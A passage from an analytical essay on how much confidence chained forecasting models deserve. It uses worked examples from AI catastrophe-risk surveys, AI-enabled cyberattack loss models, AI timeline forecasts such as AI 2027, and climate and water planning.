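The 1.6% is a geometric mean of the odds, which gives more weight to low values than the ordinary mean does. In the two-step example it would be about 12%, half the ordinary mean. But the overall chance of catastrophe is the ordinary mean, because a catastrophe would happen in 25% of cases in that example. If the draws for different steps are independent, the mean of the products equals the product of the means, which for this survey is the 18.7% in the table. Allowing for uncertainty about the parameters therefore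 lowers the typical risk but not the expected risk, and it doesn't show that other forecasters have overestimated the probability of catastrophe.

The survey records different people's opinions about one world, and some forecasters prefer the geometric mean for combining opinions. This is a reasonable defense of the 1.6% as a way to settle disagreements, but it doesn't support the claim that we probably live in a low-risk world, because a respondent who answers 1% has not made such a world more likely.

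Drawing each step separately also combines one person's answer for one step with another person's answer for the next. If the same people are pessimistic at every step, drawing the steps separately understates how often high values occur together. In the two-step example, if both probabilities were always high or always low together, the risk would be either 81% or 1%, and the average would rise from 25% to 41%.

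Bates stresses that the results depend on a chain in which every step must happen, and that even a 1.6% risk would be serious. The most useful recommendation is to spend more on finding out whether the risk is high or low. Suppose a costly precaution is worth taking only if the risk exceeds 20%. In the two-step example, the average risk of 25% justifies the precaution, but the risk exceeds 20% in only a quarter of cases. Research that identified those cases would avoid the expense in the rest.

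### Adding time to the chain

The same analyst then studied structural uncertainty by changing the form of the model. Carlsmith's chain estimates the probability that a series of steps will happen, but it doesn't account for other events that could happen first. The new model includes an AI catastrophe, a complete solution to the problem of controlling AI, and an unrelated disaster such as a nuclear war, and it counts the AI catastrophe only if it happens before the other two.

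The static chain gave a 9.8% risk of AI catastrophe, given that AGI is invented. (This analysis starts from a different figure than the one about parameters, so the two results aren't comparable.) The new model kept the probabilities of the steps fixed at their survey averages and drew only the dates at random. The risk fell to 6.7%, which means something else came first in about a third of the runs that would otherwise have ended in an AI catastrophe.

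Using only central dates would have hidden this effect. The median respondent expected a catastrophe, if one happened, between 2054 and 2057, and a solution in 2060, just too late. But about 20% of respondents expected the solution first, so it arrives in time in some of the simulated runs. The risk also depended on when AGI was invented, and roughly halved when that date moved from 2024 to 2070.

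If the probabilities of the steps stay the same, adding competing events to the model can never make an AI catastrophe more likely to happen first, so the estimate was certain to fall. Only the size of the fall is a finding. A different structural change, such as adding more routes to catastrophe, would have raised the estimate. Part of the fall is bad news, because it comes from runs in which another disaster happened first.

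The model may also count the chance of a solution twice, because respondents who expect researchers to solve the problem in time may already have given the later steps a lower probability. It also assumes a single, perfect solution whose arrival depends on time, although a solution may come in stages or depend on money and expertise. The 6.7% estimate is therefore no more reliable than the 9.8% estimate, but comparing them shows that an unstated assumption in the original chain can change the result by about a third.

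### From benchmark scores to losses from cyberattacks

Some critics think no figure of this kind should guide policy. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* accepts such forecasts as academic work, but argues that governments owe a convincing explanation to those a policy burdens, such as companies that would have to stop releasing open models. The risk of cyberattacks is easier to estimate, because they happen every year and leave at least some records.

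Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, built nine models of different attacks, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states. The project, led by the AI safety organisation SaferAI, estimates the yearly loss from each kind of attack:

expected loss = attackers × attempts per attacker × probability of success × damage per success

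The probability of success is itself calculated as a chain. The researchers divided each attack into steps from MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attackers' methods, such as gaining access and moving through a network. Experts estimated the probability of each step given that the previous one had succeeded. Where an attacker can try two methods, A and B, and needs only one to work, the model uses P(A) + P(B) − P(A) × P(B), which assumes that the methods are independent. This partly addresses Yudkowsky's objection about alternative routes, though every main step must still succeed.

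The linking variable is the hardest task that an AI system can complete on one of two benchmarks, Cybench or BountyBench. Cybench has 40 hacking competition problems, and BountyBench has 40 real software vulnerabilities. For ransomware attacks on small companies, nine cybersecurity experts estimated ten factors at five levels of difficulty. They gave a best guess, a lowest and highest plausible value, and their confidence in that range, then discussed their answers and estimated again.

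To combine the answers, Murray and colleagues fitted a distribution to each and ran a simulation. Unlike Bates's method, each run picks one expert at random and draws every factor from that expert's distributions. Suppose one expert thinks AI will change none of the four factors and another thinks it will double all of them. Picking one expert at a time gives a combined multiplier of either 1 or 16, with an average of 8.5. Mixing their answers gives an average of about 5.

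Collecting estimates this way takes weeks or months, so for the other eight models the researchers used Claude Sonnet 4.5, prompted to answer as five different experts. One human expert checked the results. On the ransomware model, which both groups estimated, the AI's probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average, but its estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70% lower. The equation contains three such quantities, so if all three were 70% too low, the expected loss would be too low by a factor of about 37. The increase in total risk calculated from the human experts' estimates was in places more than ten times the increase calculated from the AI's.

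The models suggest that the best AI systems of October 2025 raised the expected loss in seven of the nine cases. It fell for state espionage and for ransomware attacks on large companies. The AI's stated reason was that these tools might slow down or mislead skilled attackers, but part of the fall comes from how it expressed uncertainty. For quantities, the researchers used a distribution with the mean

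(lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) / 6

If the most likely value is 10 and the range is 5 to 60, the mean is 17.5. If the range narrows to between 5 and 15, the mean falls to 10, although the most likely value hasn't changed. The AI often gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the researchers had given for attacks without AI, so the expected loss could fall even when it estimated that AI would make no difference.

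Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact figures for decisions and present the models as a way for experts to find out where they disagree. The weakest stage may be the one that starts from benchmark scores. Neither benchmark tests the ability to deceive people. The researchers found no suitable test for it, so they assumed that hacking scores give some indication of it. Yet the models show the largest increase from the AI of 2025 for amateur phishing, which depends on deceiving people.

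## How much confidence a chained forecast deserves

Most published forecasts come with a range, and there is a general argument that many of these ranges are too narrow:

1. At some stage of the chain, another defensible model would change the conclusion.
2. The published range comes from a single chain, with one model at each stage.
3. The range therefore leaves out uncertainty that forecasters know about, so it is too narrow.

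Whether another model would change the conclusion depends on the question as well as the chain. Replacing a crop model can turn a global gain in calories into a loss, but India lost output in every combination of climate model and damage function that Bjordal and her co-authors tried. An analyst has to test the replacements, because it isn't enough for specialists to approve each model separately. *Why Model Credibility Isn't Enough* (Barbedienne, Lanugue and colleagues, 2026) compares five sets of rules for judging engineering simulations and finds that all five assess models one at a time. When engineers connect models, errors that are acceptable in each one can add up to an unacceptable error, and the engineers often have no data for testing the connected models as a whole.

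Many AI forecasts come from a single chain, but some include alternatives. In August 2026, for example, Lifland and colleagues combined dates based on time horizons, revenue and coding uplift, using weights that each author chose. Their range therefore includes some structural uncertainty, though the three versions share most of their other stages.

Leaving out a model doesn't always make a range too narrow. If the missing model gives the same central date with a smaller error, including it would narrow the range. A forecaster may also have chosen parameter ranges wide enough to make up for the missing models.

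However, direct evidence shows that some ranges are too narrow. In *When tails wag the decision*, Garner and Keller (2017) used a chain of two simple models. The first converts climate sensitivity into global temperature, and the second converts temperature into sea level. They ran the chain under high emissions, first with the sensitivities of 43 large climate models and then with 50,000 random draws from each of 23 probability distributions for climate sensitivity. The 43 models gave a sea-level rise of 0.81 to 1.12 metres by 2100, while the distributions together gave 0.13 to 1.25 metres. Depending on the distribution, between 8.5% and 91.8% of the probability lay outside the range from the 43 models.

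Garner and Keller explain that such an ensemble is often a collection of best estimates, because each group of modellers builds the climate it considers most realistic and nobody contributes one they consider only 5% likely. Most of the missing probability was for smaller rises, but the small part for the largest rises matters more to someone designing a sea wall. Even the wider range is incomplete, because Garner and Keller used only one sea-level model.

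METR's estimate of progress at Anthropic has a similar problem. METR found that the company's benchmark scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* But Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that other ways of analysing the data gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including other developers' models gave 1.4. A defensible change of method can therefore move the estimate outside the 95% interval. METR gives a more cautious overall range of 1.3 to 3. Outsiders can't narrow this down much because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

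### Combining models that disagree

A forecaster can combine two models by giving each a weight. The spread of the combined forecast is then

total variance = average variance within the models + variance between their means

Suppose one model dates an AI milestone to 2030 and another to 2038, each with a standard deviation of 2 years, and the forecaster weights them equally. The average variance within the models is 2² = 4. The combined mean is 2034, which is 4 years from each model's date, so the variance between the models' means is 4² = 16. The total variance is 20, which gives a standard deviation of √20, or about 4.5 years. A forecaster who published either model alone would report a standard deviation of 2 years, less than half the combined figure.

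The combined forecast has two peaks. If each model's forecast follows a bell curve, the milestone has a 19% chance of arriving within a year of 2030 and only a 6% chance of arriving within a year of 2034. The summary "2034, give or take 4.5 years" is therefore misleading, because it centers on a date that is unlikely under either model.

The weights can matter as much as the models. The chance that the milestone arrives before 2032 is 84% in the earlier model and about 0.1% in the later one. Weighting the models equally gives 42%, putting 80% of the weight on the earlier model gives 67%, and putting 20% on it gives 17%.

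Past results can help set the weights. Suppose two models start with equal weights, and one gave a 20% chance to an event that then happened while the other gave it 4%. Bayes' theorem changes their weights to 83% and 17%. Long-range forecasts provide few such tests, so their weights usually remain a matter of judgement.

Combined models are not a random sample of all possible models and often share errors, which is a good reason not to treat 4.5 years as a measurement of the true uncertainty. If both models depend on the same data, and faults in those data could shift both dates by a further 3 years, the standard deviation rises to √(20 + 9), or about 5.4 years. If one of the models is poor, 4.5 years may be too high. These problems don't justify going back to 2 years, because a forecaster who publishes one model alone assumes the other has no chance of being right.

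Shared errors also make agreement between models less informative. In August 2026 Kokotajlo found that time horizons, revenue and uplift all gave him nearly the same date for an automated coder, and he became slightly more confident. If three methods each have a typical error of 2 years and the errors are independent, their average has a typical error of about 1.2 years. If each pair of errors has a correlation of 0.7, the average has a typical error of about 1.8 years. Kokotajlo's methods use the same projections of computing power and one person's guesses about the parameters, so a slight increase in confidence was about right. Lifland and colleagues acknowledge that they may have been unconsciously biased towards their existing views when they chose the parameters.

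### When to report more than one forecast

Combining models makes sense for someone who has to act on a single probability and has a reason for the weights. If the models lead to different decisions and the evidence doesn't determine the weights, separate forecasts are more useful because the reader can see that the decision depends on which model is right.

Separate forecasts are also better when the difference between them depends on something people control. The AI Futures Project now forecasts what will happen if AI development goes as fast as technically feasible, instead of guessing how likely a slowdown is. Its probabilities therefore differ from the overall chance of an event, which includes the possibility of a slowdown. If a milestone has a 60% chance of arriving by 2030 at full speed, and there is a one-in-three chance of a slowdown that would prevent it, the overall chance is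 40%.

A forecaster can also report a range of probabilities, known as an **imprecise probability**. If she sees no reason to prefer any weight between 20% and 80% for the earlier model, she could put the chance of the milestone before 2032 at 17% to 67%. A precaution worth taking whenever the chance exceeds 10% is then worth taking at any of those weights. Whether to take a precaution that is worthwhile only above 40% depends on the weight. A forecaster who reported 42% would seem to recommend this second precaution, but only because she happened to choose equal weights.

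The limits of such a range are also partly arbitrary, and a very wide range may not help with any decision. The range is most useful when the forecaster says which weights and models she considered, so that readers can disagree with those choices.

Some forecasters instead adjust a model's output by hand. In August 2026 Brendan Halstead, a co-author of the AI Futures Project's forecasts, thought his model was too confident. It gave a 70% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035, and he lowered these to 60% and 80%. Lifland also moved his dates later to allow for unknown mistakes. He had done the same with the AI 2027 model, moving its date for a superhuman coder from December 2028 to 2030. In August he thought 2030 looked more accurate, but by November he expected a superhuman AI researcher, a harder milestone, in 2027. Unknown mistakes can make a forecast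 too late as well as too early, so allowing for them should usually widen the range in both directions.

### Testing the whole chain

Data on the final outcome can sometimes make a chain reliable even when its stages are uncertain. Suppose a forecast is the product of two factors, each uncertain by a factor of 2. If the errors are independent, the product is uncertain by a factor of about 2.7. But if forecasters have measured the product for years and know it to within 10%, an overestimate of one factor must be offset by an underestimate of the other. Someone who forecasts tomorrow's river flow every day has this kind of data and can use hundreds of past errors to set the width of the forecast range.

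This works only while the errors continue to offset each other. For each value of climate sensitivity, Garner and Keller chose the rate of ocean heat uptake that best matched the past temperature record. A sensitive climate with an ocean that absorbs heat quickly can have warmed about as much so far as a less sensitive climate with a slower ocean. But the projected sea levels for 2100 varied widely.

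When nobody can observe the final outcome, a forecaster can still replace each stage in turn, and in pairs if the models run quickly.

Comparing the chain with a shorter model shows whether the conclusion depends on the extra stages. Kwa's simpler model provided this comparison for the AI Futures Model. In November 2026, Lifland and colleagues made a similar comparison for the arrival of a superhuman AI researcher.

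| Method | Date |
|---|---|
| Full model, using runs in which AI makes progress 1.7 times as fast in November 2026 | February 2027 |
| Trend in AI's skill at choosing experiments | July or September 2027 |
| Trend in the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI automates | late 2027 |
| Trend in how much employees say AI speeds up their work | mid-2028 |

These dates are fairly close together, but the methods rely heavily on evidence from one company. The full model gives the earliest date partly because, unlike the trends, it includes further acceleration as AI automates more research.

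The full model's date is also doubtful because it uses only the runs that match the acceleration, which were a small, unusual part of the original forecast. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive of the group's model forecasts had given less than a 4% chance to an acceleration of at least 1.7 times by November. Using only the matching runs also assumes that the equations are right and only the parameters were wrong. The group investigated why its model had failed to predict the acceleration but reached no firm conclusion. The trends are therefore useful because they give dates in 2027 or 2028 without most of those equations.

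The acceleration may also have been less surprising than it seemed. If Anthropic's progress is only 1.4 times as fast as before, and AI accounts for 80% of that on a logarithmic scale, AI's contribution is a factor of about 1.3, not 1.7.

### Starting from the decision

Low confidence in a forecast can be a reason to prepare for an early date rather than wait. If the forecast for a milestone has a mean of 2034 and a standard deviation of 2 years, the milestone has about a 2% chance of arriving before 2030. The combined forecast from the two models above has the same mean but a wider range, which raises that chance to 25%.

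In climate adaptation, Wilby and Dessai recommend starting with the decision instead of the climate model. Planners first list the available measures and look for those that would be worthwhile even in today's climate. They then test these measures against a wide range of possible futures, using models to find the conditions under which the plan would fail rather than to predict the climate. They continue to monitor conditions and revise the plan.

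Suppose a town takes its water from a river, and five chains of models project that summer flow will eventually fall by 5%, 12%, 18%, 24% or 32%. Engineers calculate how large a fall each plan can cope with.

| Plan | Largest fall it can cope with | Cost | Projections it can cope with |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 10% | none | 1 of 5 |
| Repair leaking pipes | 20% | €5 million | 3 of 5 |
| Repair pipes and enlarge the reservoir | 35% | €65 million | 5 of 5 |

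The town can repair the pipes now, since this saves water whatever happens to the river. The reservoir is expensive and may never be needed, but it takes 8 years to build. If summer flow declines by at most 1 percentage point a year, the town can wait until the total decline reaches 12%, which leaves at least 8 years before it exceeds 20%. Meanwhile, the town can reserve the land and measure the river's flow.

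The speed of the change matters more to this decision than its final size, so uncertainty about the speed should be studied first, even if the projections differ mostly in the final size. If a different hydrological model changes the largest projected fall from 32% to 34%, the plan stays the same. But if a different model shows that flow could fall by 2 percentage points a year, the town has to start building when the fall reaches 4%. Barbedienne and colleagues similarly recommend judging each model by how much its errors affect the results that matter to the decision, under the conditions where someone will use it.

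The planners of London's tidal flood defences took a decision-first approach in the Thames Estuary 2100 project. They drew up a route map of possible measures so that later planners could switch to different ones as they learned more about sea-level rise.

Planners who start from the decision still need models to judge which futures are plausible. If the five projections leave out a 40% fall and it happens, even the town's most expensive plan will fail. Monitoring is also less useful when natural variability hides the trend, because a few dry summers could lead the town to build too early, and a few wet ones to wait too long.

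The same approach applies to AI, but there may be much less time to respond. Suppose a government needs two years to set up inspections of AI companies and wants them ready before AI reaches a 2,000-hour time horizon. If the horizon doubles every 4 months, it will double six times in those two years, so the government has to start when the horizon is about 31 hours. If it doubles every 7 months, the government can wait until about 185 hours. METR considers its measurements above 16 hours unreliable, so the government might not know when AI had reached either point. It would be safer to start earlier or find ways to set up inspections faster.

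In their reply to titotal, the AI Futures Project forecasters recommend plans that are robust to extreme uncertainty, including the possibility that AGI arrives soon. Zvi adds that a plan is bad if it works only when the crucial events happen in 2027. For example, a company that spends all its safety budget in 2027 would have nothing left if those events happened in 2030.

### AI 2027 compared with events

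The AI 2027 scenario included enough numerical predictions to check against events. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) compares each quantity's actual rate of progress with the rate in the scenario. Overall, progress in 2025 was about 65% as fast as predicted, though it varied between measures.

| Measure | AI 2027 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
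| Leading company's annualised revenue | $18 billion | about $20 billion |
| Leading company's valuation reaches $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Leading company's lead over its rivals | 3 to 9 months | 0 to 2 months |

The overall figure for the pace of progress depends on how the predictions are averaged. Averaging by category gave 58% to 66% of the predicted pace, while the 15 individual predictions had a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. Seven of the 15 were about computing power, and the group didn't want these to dominate because it is less sure what a given amount of computing power can achieve. This is reasonable, but the choice of average can move the forecast by 11 months. In the scenario, which was published in April 2025, the rapid progress that follows full coding automation begins about 21 months after publication. If progress continued at 58% of the predicted pace,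 those 21 months would become 36, and the rapid progress would begin in April 2028. At 84%, it would begin in May 2027.

The comparison for time horizons also depended on a modelling choice. METR's measurements rose 1.04 times as fast as a central path from the original AI 2027 model, but only 0.66 times as fast as the curve on the graph that contained a coding mistake. AI could therefore appear to be on schedule or well behind it, based on the same data.

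In August 2026 the group raised its overall estimate to between 70% and 90%. Part of the increase may have come from dropping the predictions for benchmarks in mid-2025 and computing power in late 2025. The scenario's title for early 2026, "Coding Automation", proved apt, but its prediction that China would bring its AI projects together by mid-2026 had apparently not come true. In November the group calculated that the acceleration due to AI was five months ahead of the scenario, so the scenario was too slow on at least one measure, although it was too fast on most.

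This exercise tests the speed of one course of events, but not whether the forecasters' ranges were wide enough. The forecasters also chose the measures and graded their own work, though they published the individual results. Most importantly, the exercise can't yet test the later stages, in which AI greatly accelerates its own development.

Cotra's 2020 Bio Anchors model shows why each stage of a chain needs its own test. The model used comparisons with biological brains to estimate how much computing power transformative AI would need, then estimated when someone could afford it. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* argues that the biological comparisons have held up well, although the model's median date of 2053 now looks much too late. The post attributes the main error to another stage, citing a 2025 report card in which John Crox compared an updated version of the model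 with real data. The model's estimates of spending and computing prices were close, but algorithms improved by about 200% a year instead of the 30% it assumed. Over five years, that is a factor of 243 instead of 3.7.

### Forecasts without an explicit chain

Forecasts based on judgement instead of chained models also involve assumptions about how one thing leads to another. Todd (2026) gives an example in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. In early 2025 he didn't know whether the faster AI progress since 2024 would continue or return to the earlier trend, so many of his forecasts fell about halfway between the two. In effect, he gave two models equal weight. The faster trend continued, and his forecasts were too low.

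Todd also took part in LEAP, a panel in which the Forecasting Research Institute asks experts, superforecasters and the public about AI. The table compares some of the forecasts with what happened.

| Measure | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a test of difficult mathematics | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
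| 80% time horizon | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | reached in April 2026 |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

On the two tests, Todd predicted faster progress than most of the panel. He concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, that AI experts underestimated it less, and that company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Many of these errors come from underestimating the same acceleration, so they are not separate pieces of evidence. Forecasters did better on the economy, where most correctly expected little effect on GDP and employment by now.

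Forecasts based on judgement can overestimate progress as well as underestimate it. In a separate survey about 2025, respondents predicted a score of 88% on SWE-bench Verified by the end of the year, but the actual score was 81%. They also predicted only about half the revenue that AI companies earned. Whether these forecasters seem too optimistic or too pessimistic therefore depends on which of the two measures someone checks.

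A good record of predicting benchmark scores also doesn't show whose long-range forecasts to trust. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* points out that people can agree about future scores but disagree about when AI will match human abilities, because some consider the tests a poor measure of progress towards that. They disagree about the later step from test scores to human abilities, even if none of them has written it down as a model.

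Judgement forecasts of more general AI vary widely too. In July 2026 Metaculus, a website that combines forecasts from many people, gave August 2028 for "weakly general AI" and October 2032 for the first general AI system. The LEAP experts' median for AGI that spring was 2050, assuming it arrives before 2100. Part of the gap between 2032 and 2050 comes from the definition, since LEAP's requires AI to outperform 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. About 1,900 people contributed to the 2032 forecast, but averaging their answers removes only the errors they don't share. Neither forecast comes with an explicit model, so nobody can change the definition and recalculate the date.
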